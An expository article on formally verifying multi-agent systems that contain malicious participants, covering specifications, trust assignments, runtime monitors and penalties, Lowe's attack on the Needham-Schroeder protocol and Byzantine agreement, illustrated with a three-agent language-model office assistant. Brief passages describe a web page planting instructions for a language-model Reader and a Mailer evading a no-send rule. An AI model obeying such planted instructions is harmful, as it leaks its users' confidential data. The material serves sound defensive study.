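# Formal verification and enforcement in multi-agent systems with malicious participants

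## Specifications, proofs, trust and enforcement in a system of many agents

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. This is difficult for a multi-agent system, in which several participants (programs, machines or people) each choose their own actions and the outcome depends on all the choices together. Ferrando and Malvone, in *Don’t Trust Your Agents, Verify Them*, count autonomous vehicles, trading algorithms and internet routing among such systems. Malicious participants make verification harder, because a proof normally starts from a description of what the participants do, and a malicious one may not follow it. Work on this problem uses four concepts: specification (what should happen), verification (a proof that a design makes it happen), trust (whose good conduct the proof relies on) and enforcement (what prevents or punishes bad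 conduct).

### Three agents and one rule

Suppose an office assistant consists of three agents. The Reader fetches web pages, the Filer opens files and the Mailer sends messages. In a current product, each might be a language-model agent, meaning a language model that chooses which software tools to call and in what order. The owner imposes one rule, that no message may be sent once the Filer has opened a confidential file.

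Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* used nearly the same rule, "No Send after FileRead", for downloaded programs that might leak what they had read. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) includes a similar rule among those people now want for AI agents, that no external message may derive from a source labeled confidential. Enforcing that rule requires tracking where a message's content came from. Schneider's rule depends only on the order of events, so it is far easier to check, but it also forbids harmless messages, such as a lunch invitation sent after a file read.

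A trace is the sequence of actions in one run of the system. Here are two:

- Acceptable: the Reader fetches a page, the Mailer sends a summary of it, the Filer opens the confidential salary file.
- Unacceptable: the Reader fetches a page, the Filer opens the confidential salary file, the Mailer sends a summary of the page.

Both traces contain the same three actions, and in the unacceptable one every agent still does only its ordinary job. Only the order is wrong, and no single agent determines it. Ferrando and Malvone assert, without giving figures, that most failures in multi-agent systems are of this kind. In one of their cases, from 2008, a local internet routing policy accidentally advertised a route to YouTube. The networks involved followed correct local rules, but the advertisement spread and diverted traffic worldwide.

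### What a specification can demand

A specification is a precise statement of which traces are acceptable. Temporal logic is a family of languages for statements about order in time. In temporal logic, the owner's rule is □(read → □¬send), where □ means "at every point from here on". The formula means that whenever a confidential read occurs, no send occurs from then on.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) distinguished two kinds of requirement. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, every trace that violates the property has a finite prefix that no continuation can make acceptable. The owner's rule is a safety property because once a read is followed by a send, nothing the agents do later can make the trace satisfy the rule. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Formally, every finite trace α has some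 continuation β such that αβ satisfies the property. "The Reader eventually fetches every page the user asks for" is a liveness property because the page may still arrive, however long the user has waited. With a thirty-second deadline, it becomes a safety property, because any violation is definite once the deadline passes.

A designer needs both safety and liveness properties, because three agents that do nothing satisfy the owner's rule, and only a liveness property rules them out. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program finishes with the right answer" combines the safety property "it never finishes with a wrong answer" and the liveness property "it finishes".

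Some requirements can be checked only by comparing traces. For example, the owner may want the Mailer's messages to reveal nothing about salaries. Checking this means comparing runs to see whether the messages would change if the salaries did. Schneider therefore defines a security policy as a condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. The owner's rule about order is a simpler substitute for the secrecy that the owner presumably wants.

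### Models and proofs

One design meant to satisfy the rule requires the Filer to notify the Mailer and wait for a reply before opening any confidential file. When the Mailer receives the notice, it permanently stops sending and only then replies.

A model is a simplified mathematical description of such a design that gives its possible states, its starting states and the steps that lead from one state to another. For the owner's rule, each state only needs to record whether the Mailer is still active and whether the Filer has opened a confidential file. Verification means showing that every run of the model satisfies the specification. Ferrando and Malvone write this as M ⊨ φ, where M is the model, φ is the specification and ⊨ means "satisfies".

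Model checking does this by exhaustive search, using a program that visits every state the model can reach. The two facts allow four combinations. The design starts with the Mailer active and the file unopened, then the Mailer stops, and then the file is opened. It never reaches the fourth combination, an active Mailer and an opened file, the only one where a forbidden send could occur.

Theorem proving establishes the same result by deduction, usually with software that checks each step. The Filer opens a confidential file only after the Mailer replies, the Mailer replies only after it has stopped, and a stopped Mailer never sends anything. Therefore, the Mailer never sends anything after the Filer opens a confidential file.

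When some agents are hostile, a proof has a great advantage over testing the assistant for a month, because it covers states that ordinary use never reaches. Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, observes that systems with many happy users often contain thousands of bugs, because ordinary use enters very few of a system's possible states. Attackers try to push the system into the others. However, a proof covers those states only in the model, and each premise in the deduction above describes what some agent does. The premise that an agent behaves as its part of the design prescribes is the compliance assumption, and authors often leave it unstated.

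### Faulty, self-interested and malicious participants

Suppose the Mailer replies to the Filer's notice and then sends a message anyway. It may have crashed and restarted with no memory of the notice, its operator may earn a fee for each message, or an attacker who wants the salaries may control it. The trace is the same in all three cases, but the kind of guarantee a designer can make in advance differs.

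*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, divides human-made faults by objective. Malicious faults are those that someone introduces to cause harm, while non-malicious faults include honest mistakes, bad decisions and incompetence. The paper's dependability specification names the classes of fault that the designer expects and sets an acceptable frequency and severity of failure. This is reasonable for accidents, because a crash at exactly the wrong moment is rare and an engineer can estimate how rare. The estimate is of little use against an attacker, who chooses when to cause the failure.

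A self-interested participant departs from the protocol only when it gains by doing so, and then always does. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) built a backup service in which members store one another's data and no central authority controls their machines. Older fault-tolerance methods treated every deviation as a fault and needed a limit on the number of faults, so they don't work where every member would gain by cheating a little. Models that assume pure self-interest may fail if a single member behaves irrationally. Aiyer and colleagues allowed every member to be selfish, provided that the protocol makes cooperation in each member's interest, and also allowed up to (n − 2)/3 of the n members to behave arbitrarily. In a group of 30 co-workers, one of the settings they had in mind, up to nine could behave arbitrarily.

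Byzantine members, to use the standard term from distributed computing, are those that may behave arbitrarily, whether they are broken machines or hostile ones. Grouping the two is reasonable when the aim is a guarantee against any behaviour, since the guarantee must hold regardless of the cause. In that sense, "malicious agent" and "Byzantine agent" are interchangeable. Selfish members who collude also count as Byzantine, because the protocol's incentives address members individually.

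The promise has to hold for every strategy a malicious participant might use. Aiyer and colleagues point out that designers have to prove a protocol meets its goals whatever the participants do within the adversary model, because testing it against attacks its creator has thought of is not sufficient. An adversary model states what malicious agents can see, send, change and share. It has to set some limits, because no protocol between the Filer and the Mailer would help if a malicious Reader could open the salary file and post it on the web unaided.

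A malicious agent doesn't have to start out as one. Lampson's list of threats to a system includes bad agents that give instructions to "good but gullible programs", and he notes that the trick can cascade through several levels of gullibility. A web page can contain instructions addressed to the Reader. If the Reader is a language model and follows them, then for the purposes of a proof it has deviated from the protocol, even though nobody built it to do harm.

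### Trust as dependence

Trust as a technical term describes dependence, whereas in everyday speech it means thinking well of someone. Avižienis and colleagues define it as "accepted dependence", meaning that one system trusts another to the extent that it accepts being worse off if the other fails. Lampson uses "trusted computing base" for all the hardware, software and settings on which a system's security depends, whether or not they are trustworthy.

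A more demanding specification tends to put more components in the trusted computing base. In one of Lampson's examples, an office wants its machines to reach the web but no other internet service, and wants nobody outside to reach in. Security then depends only on the firewall. If the office also wants to prevent downloaded software from running, the base also includes the browser and its settings.

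A trust assignment states which agents a proof assumes will comply, and in what respect. For the office assistant, the proof assumes that the Filer gives notice and waits, and that the Mailer stops before it replies. It does not need to assume that the Reader complies, as long as the Reader cannot open files, send messages or alter how the other two behave.

### Prevention, interception and penalties

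The assistant's owner can enforce a rule at three points. The owner could make the forbidden action impossible by keeping confidential files on a machine with no outgoing connection. The owner could also block the action when an agent attempts it, using a gate between the Mailer and the network that closes as soon as the Filer opens a confidential file. Or the owner could let messages through, keep a log, and withdraw the Mailer's account after a violation.

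*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) covers all of these. It contrasts design-time changes to the model, which remove a step altogether, with guards, its term for mechanisms that disable a step only when the history so far makes that step dangerous. A guard leaves agents more freedom: the Mailer can work normally all morning if nobody opens a confidential file before noon. A guard is one form of runtime monitor, a mechanism that observes actions as agents attempt them and can refuse, change or report them. The specification a monitor upholds is its policy. A monitor works only under complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action passes through it. Even then, it observes only the run in progress, whereas a theorem prover reasons about all possible runs, so there are some specifications a monitor cannot enforce.

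Penalties suit rules that agents are able to break, which researchers on multi-agent systems call norms. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of returning library books within two weeks: no mechanism can make lateness impossible, so the library fines people. Where there is a choice, they note, prevention is commonly thought to make a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Harsh sanctions carry a risk of their own, since an agent that has already incurred the maximum has no reason to hold back from further violations. (They reserve the word "enforcement" for sanctions and call prevention "regimentation"; Schneider means by enforcement a mechanism that halts a run before the violation. The broad sense, which takes in all three, is more useful where agents may be malicious.)

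Lampson rates penalties highly. In the physical world, he says, a wrongdoer weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, and security depends more on police than on locks. That reasoning fits the self-interested Mailer well. It doesn't apply to the Mailer that crashed, and it applies little to an attacker who is beyond reach or who wants the harm for its own sake. Remedies after the event also work poorly for secrecy, because punishing a leak does not make the message secret again. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to fit the response to the offender by separating the monitoring of behaviour from the judgement of what type of disobedience it was. Trolls, for example, are sanctioned and have no part in reforming the norms, whereas some other disobedience is sanctioned but also counts as a signal for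 reform.

### One current division of the field

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on language-model agents into specification, verification and enforcement. Given a task, an agent produces a plan π, a finite sequence of actions, which is checked against a safety property φ. Specification covers how human requirements are turned into φ, verification covers whether π satisfies φ (π ⊨ φ), and enforcement covers what happens when it does not. The check can take place before the plan runs, while it runs, or afterwards, when it can support an audit but not prevent harm. Of the 38 studies covered, 15 deal with verification, 10 with enforcement and 8 with specification. One study belongs to two groups, and six are background works outside the three categories. The counts are rough because a repeat search found ten relevant studies that the original search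 had missed. The findings are discouraging both on translating requirements into formulas and on whether blocking unsafe actions leads to safe results.

The survey's arrangement is useful, but it was designed for a somewhat different problem. The object under test is typically one plan from one agent, whereas M ⊨ φ concerns every run of a whole system. Both multi-agent verification studies in the survey combine the agents into a single machine. Trust has no heading of its own, and attacks on the checking machinery appear only in a list of ten open problems. When a participant may be malicious, it matters whose compliance the result depends on.

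For the office assistant, let φ be the owner's rule and M the model in which all three agents follow the design, so that M ⊨ φ. Suppose one agent can now take any action available to it while the other two still follow the design. Does φ still hold in every trace? If not, which weaker property does hold, and what would a trust assignment, a monitor or a penalty have to provide to restore φ?

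## Why a proof about compliant agents does not cover a malicious one

### The argument step by step

The model of the office assistant has one part for each agent. Let P₁ be the behaviour that the design prescribes for the Reader, P₂ the Filer's and P₃ the Mailer's. The symbol ‖ means that the parts run side by side and exchange messages. For a system of n agents, a typical proof establishes

P₁ ‖ P₂ ‖ … ‖ Pₙ ⊨ φ

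In words, every trace that the n prescribed behaviours can produce together satisfies φ. If agent i is malicious, it runs some other process X in place of Pᵢ, and the owner needs a different statement:

P₁ ‖ … ‖ X ‖ … ‖ Pₙ ⊨ φ

The proof does not establish this statement, for the following reasons:

1. The proof covers only the traces that P₁ to Pₙ can produce together.
2. A malicious agent can run any process X that the adversary model permits.
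3. Some of these processes can act in ways that Pᵢ never does, which adds traces to the system.
4. The proof gives no information about the added traces, so one of them may violate φ.

If X can do only what Pᵢ could have done, the system gains no new traces, so every safety property still holds. For example, if a Mailer follows the design for an hour and then crashes permanently, the safety properties still hold, but a liveness property may fail because the user's messages never go out. A malicious agent has no reason to limit itself to what Pᵢ could have done.

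In the office assistant, suppose X is a Mailer that replies to the Filer's notice but keeps sending messages. The system can then produce the trace "notice, reply, confidential read, send", which breaks the owner's rule. The original deduction is still valid, but it assumes that the Mailer replies only after it has stopped sending, which is false of X. A malicious Filer can also break the rule by opening the file without giving notice. The proof must therefore assume that the Filer and the Mailer comply, but it doesn't need to assume this of the Reader, which can neither open files nor send messages.

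A system's owner usually cannot find out in advance how a malicious agent is designed. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* notes that other parties don't know the internal designs of agents on the internet, so they can't assume the agents will comply with a protocol. *Analysis of security protocols as open systems* (Martinelli, 2003) models a protocol as a system with an unspecified component that may be hostile.

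The Reader's harmlessness also depends on the model's assumption that the Filer knows the reply to its notice came from the Mailer. Computers on a network use authentication protocols to establish who sent a message, and the best-known case of a proof that missed a malicious participant concerns one of these protocols.

### The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, designed protocols that let two parties confirm each other's identity over a network. They assumed that an intruder could alter, copy, replay or invent messages on every communication path. They trusted the parties, whom they called principals, more. They assumed that each principal had a secure machine, and they designed the protocols for "principals that choose to communicate securely". Needham (2000), in *Keynote Address*,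 described the assumption as honest people and correct programs in a "thoroughly wicked" environment.

In the public-key version, each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a matching secret key, which only that party can use to decrypt it. The protocol also uses nonces, which are fresh random numbers that nobody can guess. Four of its seven messages fetch public keys from a server. The other three, between an initiator A and a responder B, do the authentication:

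1. A → B: {Na, A}, encrypted for B
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}, encrypted for A
3. A → B: {Nb}, encrypted for B

A invents the nonce Na and sends it with A's name in message 1. Only B can decrypt message 1, so when Na comes back in message 2, A concludes that B is at the other end. B invents Nb, which only A can extract from message 2, so when Nb comes back in message 3, B concludes that A is at the other end and is trying to talk to B. But B can infer only that A decrypted message 2, not that A meant message 3 for B.

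Needham and Schroeder ended their paper by warning that protocols like theirs are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that are unlikely to show up in normal operation, and they asked for techniques to verify such protocols.

### A proof that assumed honest participants

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) presents a logic for tracking what each party is entitled to believe as messages arrive. For example, suppose P believes that only P and Q know a secret Y. If P receives a message that uses Y as proof of identity, P may conclude that Q once sent it. If the message also contains something fresh, such as a nonce that P has just generated, P may conclude that Q sent it recently and still believes its contents.

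For the public-key protocol, Burrows and colleagues derived that each party ends up knowing the other's public key, that A believes B regards Nb as a secret between the two of them, and that B believes A regards Na in the same way. They added that the two could use the nonces to authenticate later messages, so that if B receives a message X together with Na, encrypted for B, then B may deduce that A sent X.

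"A Logic of Authentication" allows for hostile intruders but makes "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal". In discussing another protocol, Burrows and colleagues remark that none of their examples copes with a malicious participant, because either party could reveal its keys to someone else. Accordingly, they define a run of a protocol as one in which the parties exchange all the prescribed messages, and they assume that a party believes what it says in a run.

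The derivation also starts from initial beliefs, including B's belief that Nb is a secret between A and B. The proof therefore assumes the secrecy of Nb and does not establish it. Burrows and colleagues acknowledge that some beliefs may be false, and that the conclusions are guaranteed to be true only if all the initial beliefs are true.

### An attack by a legitimate participant

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how to make that belief false. The attacker, C, is an ordinary user of the network with its own public key. The attack begins when A opens a session with C. C then opens a session with B while posing as A, and alternates between the two sessions. In the table, C(A) means C posing as A.

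| Step | Session | Message | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with C | A → C: {Na, A} | C |
| 2 | C(A) with B | C(A) → B: {Na, A} | B |
| 3 | C(A) with B | B → C(A): {Na, Nb} | A |
| 4 | A with C | C → A: {Na, Nb} | A |
| 5 | A with C | A → C: {Nb} | C |
| 6 | C(A) with B | C(A) → B: {Nb} | B |

At step 1, C decrypts A's message, as A intends, then encrypts the same contents for B. B answers with Na and Nb in a message that only A can read. C intercepts this message and forwards it to A unchanged, as its own reply. A finds Na inside, as expected, assumes that C invented Nb, and sends Nb back encrypted for C. C decrypts Nb and passes it to B, who now believes that A has set up a session with B.

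C reads only messages that A encrypted for it, and gets A to decrypt the one message it can't read, so it never has to break any encryption. A and B both follow the protocol exactly. C first deviates from it by passing on a nonce that A sent it in confidence. Meadows's *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* explains that the 1989 proof failed because its logic relies on the parties not divulging secrets, and the intruder in this attack is willing to divulge them.

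Lowe points out that if B is a bank that accepts the two nonces as proof of identity, C can send it an order in A's name to transfer £1,000 from A's account to C's. Meadows adds that even if the parties authenticate later messages with digital signatures, so that C can no longer impersonate A, B still wrongly believes that A contacted it.

The same attack could defeat the owner's rule in the office assistant even if the Filer and the Mailer both follow the design. Suppose the agents identify one another with this protocol, and a malicious Reader controls the network between them. The Mailer opens a session with the Reader to collect a summary, and the Reader uses that session to pose as the Mailer to the Filer. When the Filer sends notice that it is about to open the salary file, the Reader intercepts the notice, guesses what it is without being able to read it, and replies in the Mailer's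 name. The Filer then opens the file, while the Mailer keeps sending because it never received the notice. The owner can therefore leave the Reader out of the trust assignment only if the authentication protocol withstands a dishonest participant.

### Repairing the protocol

Lowe's repair adds B's name to message 2:

2. B → A: {Na, Nb, B}, encrypted for A

If C forwards this message to A, A finds B's name where it expects C's and stops. C can't change the name because it can't decrypt the message. The repair follows earlier advice from Abadi and Needham that a message should name any party whose identity is essential to its meaning. At this stage, Lowe only conjectured that the new version was secure.

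Burrows and colleagues had come close to the same discovery. Their 1989 report describes an attack on X.509, a draft standard for signed communication, in which an intruder gets A to start a session with it and uses A's answer to convince B that an old message from A is recent. One fix they propose is to include B's name in the last message. Their logic exposed this flaw because they could not derive that the first message was recent. In the public-key protocol, the flaw concerned the secrecy of Nb, which they had assumed at the start, so the derivation succeeded despite the flaw.

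### Searching with the most general intruder

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe explains how model checking finds the attack. He describes each party as a process in CSP, a mathematical notation for systems whose parts exchange messages. The program FDR then checks whether the specification allows every trace of the system. The specification that protects B allows B to commit to a session with A only if A has started a run with B.

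The intruder is a process too, but Lowe did not program it with any particular attack. It can overhear or intercept any message, decrypt whatever the sender encrypted for it, build new messages from nonces it knows, and replay encrypted parts that it can't read. Its state records the nonces it knows and the messages it has been unable to decrypt, and at each point it may take any action that this knowledge permits. It is also a user of the network, so others may start sessions with it.

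Lowe calls this the most general intruder. It can do anything a particular X could do within the limits of the adversary model. If the system satisfies φ with the general intruder in it, it also satisfies φ with any such X, so nobody has to guess which X the attacker will choose.

FDR confirmed that A commits to a session with B only when B has taken part. The corresponding check for B failed. FDR produced an eight-event trace after which B commits to a session with A, although A has tried to contact only the intruder.

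### From a small system to one of any size

An exhaustive search needs a finite system, so Lowe checked the repaired protocol with one initiator, one responder and the intruder, allowing each honest party a single run. FDR found no attack, but one might need more runs or participants. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

The proof works backwards from what the intruder needs to know. Suppose it is posing as A to B in a system of any size:

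- To finish, the intruder must return Nb, which B has sent in a message encrypted for A.
- The intruder can't decrypt that message. Lowe shows that it can then succeed only by replaying the encrypted part as message 2 of another run and learning what it needs from the reply.
- Only A can decrypt the replayed part, so A must be the initiator of the other run.
- The replayed part contains B's name, so A accepts it only if A is trying to talk to B.

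Then A has started a run with B, so B's conclusion is correct. The last step is missing in the original protocol because message 2 does not contain B's name, so A can accept the replay while talking to the intruder.

If the intruder poses as B to A instead, it needs at most one extra run, so the search of the small system would have found the attack. Several intruders working together are no more powerful than one. Any attack by a group still works if all their names, keys and nonces are replaced with those of a single intruder, provided that honest parties' behavior does not depend on the values of other parties' nonces.

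The result depends on further assumptions about what the intruder can do. Lowe assumes that the intruder cannot guess keys or alter an encrypted message that it cannot read. The proof does not apply to cipher block chaining, a method of encryption that can let an attacker split an encrypted message into separately usable pieces. Meadows dropped a different assumption, that parties can always tell a nonce from a name, and found another attack on the original protocol. Posing as A, the intruder starts a run with B using a nonce of its own, and B replies with that nonce and B's secret nonce, Nb, encrypted together for A. The intruder passes this reply to A as the first message of a new run, so A reads it as a nonce followed by a name. A then sends the supposed name, which is Nb, to the key server unencrypted.

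Paulson, in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, dismisses several attacks of this sort as purely theoretical. They depend on one kind of data passing for another, but real message fields have fixed lengths and the wrong data would not fit. He also describes a real attack that his own proof missed. He had proved a protocol secure assuming ideal encryption, but the actual design used a simpler operation, exclusive-or. With exclusive-or, any participant who cheated could obtain every session key that the server had distributed in the run.

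### Whether the 1989 proof was simply a bad one

Lowe calls the 1989 proof incorrect. If that is the whole explanation, the case shows only that people make mistakes in proofs, and more care would have prevented the problem.

Needham objected that the attack lay outside what he and Schroeder had claimed. The intruder they considered controlled the network but was not one of the parties, and the attack requires A to open a session with the attacker. Paulson accepts that the protocol is correct by its own design criteria. Anderson and Bond make a similar point in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation* about an earlier criticism of the 1978 work. They say the work claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. On this view, the mistake was to apply the proof where its assumptions did not hold.

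A later proof by a different method is good evidence that formal methods as such were not at fault. Paulson (1998), in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, used a theorem prover and placed no limit on the number of parties or runs. Like the intruder in the model-checking work, his attacker takes part under its own identity, and the others accept it as honest. It also holds the secret keys of an arbitrary set of other parties.

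With this attacker in the model, Paulson could prove the original protocol's guarantees for A. He could not prove that Nb stays secret, because he could not rule out the case where A has started a run with a compromised party and is about to send it Nb. This is the attack in the table above. He could prove only that if B receives Nb back, A must have sent it to somebody. Once message 2 included B's name, he could prove that Nb stays secret.

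A model checker and a theorem prover gave the same results for both versions of the protocol when the attacker could be a participant. The original protocol meets its aims against an attacker who controls only the network. The result therefore depends on the adversary model, whichever of these methods is used. The 1989 logic also has a weakness of its own, because it assumes the secrecy that the attack destroys. But that too is an assumption about the participants, and Burrows and colleagues had said that they were not considering malicious ones.

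The attack deceives B, even though A was the one who chose to talk to C. Paulson makes this point in answer to the objection that A was careless and deserved no protection. Accepting that objection would make B's guarantee depend on A being careful about whom it contacts, which is a stronger assumption than honesty. Care might not be enough either, because the attack also works if A contacts an honest party whose secret key has been stolen. The stronger adversary model is therefore the right one for an open network, where B can't supervise A's choice of contacts. That model is now usual in protocol verification, and other fields have their own methods for covering every behaviour of a malicious agent.

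### Detecting that an assumption has failed

If a proof relies on compliance, a system can at least check that assumption while it runs. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) does this by using one formal description both as the model of the environment in the proof and as the basis for a runtime monitor.

One example is a cruise-control program whose environment includes a human driver. The program receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. The property to be proved was roughly that whenever conditions stop being safe, the car either brakes or eventually finds them safe again. With no assumptions about the driver, the proof took about 20 minutes and covered 949 states. Under the assumption that the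 driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, it took under five minutes and covered 355 states. A designer may therefore want a compliance assumption even when nobody is malicious, because it makes the proof smaller and faster.

Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that it no longer overrode the driver. A driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions can now prevent the car from ever braking, so the property is false in general. The proof still succeeds because the property remains true in the model, which assumes a well-behaved driver. In a simple motorway simulation, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor logged an error when the driver accelerated unsafely and reported which assumption the driver had violated.

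The operator learns from the report that the proof no longer applies to this run, but the report does not stop the crash. If the assumption fails during testing, the developer can revise it and repeat the proof. If it fails after deployment, Ferrando and colleagues recommend handing control to a human or a failsafe system, or reasoning afresh about whether the car is safe. The original proof can't show that any of these will work, because it covers only runs in which the assumption holds.

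For the office assistant, a similar monitor could check that the Mailer sends nothing after replying to a notice. If the confidential file is already open, the first violation the monitor detects is the message that breaks the owner's rule. The authentication attack is harder to detect because every message A and B receive follows the protocol. A sees a normal session with C, and B sees what looks like a normal session with A. Someone would have to compare their records to notice that B had completed a session with A that A never started.

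## Proofs that hold whatever the malicious agents do

A monitor that reports a broken assumption cannot take back a leaked salary. The owner would rather have a proof that never relied on the leaking agent in the first place. Let H be the set of agents that the trust assignment lists as compliant, and let P_H be their prescribed behaviours running side by side. The stronger statement is

P_H ‖ X ⊨ φ, for every X that the adversary model permits

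X now stands for all the malicious agents together, since they may share what they know and coordinate. A proof that holds whatever X does usually requires a weaker φ. We cannot prove that a malicious Mailer will deliver the user's messages, so φ has to be about what the honest agents do, or what X cannot cause however it behaves.

Malicious agents can behave in infinitely many ways, so nobody can check them all. Researchers instead put a single worst-case attacker into the model, treat the system's run as a game against the malicious agents, or design a protocol that works when honest agents outnumber malicious ones by a large enough margin.

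### One attacker that covers all the others

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described the standard attacker on communication protocols in 1983. Like Lowe's most general intruder, it controls the network and is also one of its users. Later work usually writes its powers as deduction rules. Let K be everything the attacker knows at some moment, including all the messages it has overheard, everyone's public keys and its own secret key. From K it can derive more:

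- Pairing: from m₁ and m₂, derive the combined message (m₁, m₂).
- Splitting: from (m₁, m₂), derive m₁ and m₂.
- Encryption: from a message m and a public key, derive m encrypted with that key.
- Decryption: from an encrypted message and the matching secret key, derive the contents.

The attacker can also invent fresh nonces, block any message, and send anyone any message it can derive, under any name. It has no other powers. In particular, it can't learn anything from an encrypted message without the key.

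If an attacker C in the repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol holds {Na, Nb, B} encrypted for A, C could extract Nb only with the decryption rule. That rule needs A's secret key, which no rule produces, so C can only forward the message whole or withhold it.

For a fixed K, a program can quickly decide whether the attacker can derive a given secret. But K grows with every session, and the attacker may open as many sessions as it likes. With no limit on sessions, no algorithm can decide for every protocol whether a secret stays secret. Lowe avoided this problem by proving by hand that checking a small system was enough, and Paulson avoided it with a proof by induction.

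The guarantee covers only attacks that the rules describe, which is why Paulson's proof did not rule out the exclusive-or attack. The rules describe only what the attacker can learn and send, and they assume that honest agents process each message exactly as the protocol prescribes. A language model that obeys instructions hidden in a message gives the attacker a power outside these rules.

### Safety as a game

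For requirements on single traces, such as the owner's rule, it is enough to add the most general attacker and run an ordinary model checker. This method can wrongly pass requirements about what remains possible. Suppose the owner wants the user always to be able to get a message out. A model that contains every move open to X also contains runs in which X cooperates, so the requirement appears to hold even though a real X may never cooperate.

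Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced module checking in 1996 to check that a property holds whatever a system's environment does. They separate the states in which the system moves from those in which its environment moves. In its own states, the environment may refuse any available moves as long as it leaves at least one, and the property must hold under every pattern of refusals. For CTL, a common temporal logic for statements about possible futures, ordinary model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, whereas module checking can take time exponential in the length of the formula.

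Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Kupferman, names the agents on each side. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G safe means that the agents in C have a strategy that keeps the system safe at every point, whatever everyone else does. A small game between the Filer and a possibly malicious Mailer shows how to evaluate it:

| State | Mailer | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
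| q₀ (start) | active | unopened |
| q₁ | stopped | unopened |
| q₂ | active | open |
| q₃ | stopped | open |
| bad | has sent a message after the read | open |

In each round the Filer opens the file or waits, while the Mailer sends, idles or stops. Suppose that stopping is irreversible because the Mailer gives up its network connection. To evaluate ⟨⟨Filer⟩⟩G safe, a model checker starts with every state except bad and deletes those from which the Filer can't be sure of staying in the set:

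1. It deletes q₂, because the Mailer can send there whatever the Filer does.
2. It keeps q₀, because the Filer can wait, and the next state is then q₀ or q₁.
3. It keeps q₁ and q₃, because a stopped Mailer can't send.

The starting state survives, so the formula is true. The Filer's strategy is to wait until the Mailer has stopped and then open the file. By contrast, ⟨⟨Reader⟩⟩G safe is false, because the Filer and the Mailer can together reach the bad state and the Reader has no move that prevents it.

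This strategy requires the Filer to see whether the Mailer has stopped. If the Filer sees only the Mailer's replies, a malicious Mailer can make q₀ and q₁ look identical, and the Filer must then do the same thing in both. Its only safe strategy is never to open the file. ⟨⟨Filer⟩⟩G safe is still true, but the strategy that makes it true is useless, much like three agents satisfying the owner's rule by doing nothing.

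Partial information also makes checking harder. Ferrando and Malvone (2021), in *Combine Model Checking and Runtime Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that ATL model checking is P-complete when every agent sees the whole state. It therefore takes time polynomial in the size of the game, which tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. When agents see only part of the state and can remember the history, the problem is undecidable. They list two ways around this: approximating the game by one with full information, and limiting how much the agents remember.

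A true ATL formula shows that some behaviour would work for C, but not that the installed programs behave that way. A false one is more conclusive, because if C has no winning strategy even with full information, then no protocol for C will work. The most famous result about malicious participants is an impossibility result of this kind.

### Agreement despite traitors

Suppose the owner replaces the Filer with several copies on separate machines, so that one hijacked copy can't open a file alone. The copies must now agree on what the Mailer told them, and a malicious Mailer may tell some of them that it has stopped and others that it has not. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, put this as a story about a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, when any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. They require two things:

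- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Three generals can't achieve this with one traitor among them if they use ordinary unsigned messages. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- Lieutenant 2 is lying. The commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
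- The commander is lying and gave the two lieutenants different orders.

Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages either way, so it must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells it to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks and the other retreats. (After giving this argument, Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of it, because they have seen equally plausible proofs of false results in this area. They refer to an earlier paper for the rigorous version.)

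"The Byzantine Generals Problem" extends its impossibility result for three generals to larger groups by simulation. Suppose 3f generals could cope with f traitors. Then three generals could cope with one traitor by each simulating f of the 3f generals, which contradicts the earlier result. Tolerating f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals. The bound is the same if the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

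Counting votes gives the same number and shows more clearly where it comes from. Suppose n agents vote, at most f are malicious, and an honest agent acts on a decision once q agents have voted for it.

1. The malicious agents may never vote, so an honest agent can't insist on more than n − f votes. Hence q ≤ n − f.
2. Any two groups of q agents have at least 2q − n members in common.
3. If all the common members are malicious, they can vote one way in the first group and the opposite way in the second, and two honest agents then act on contradictory decisions. To rule this out, the overlap must be larger than f, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1.
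4. Setting q to its largest value, n − f, gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, and so n ≥ 3f + 1.

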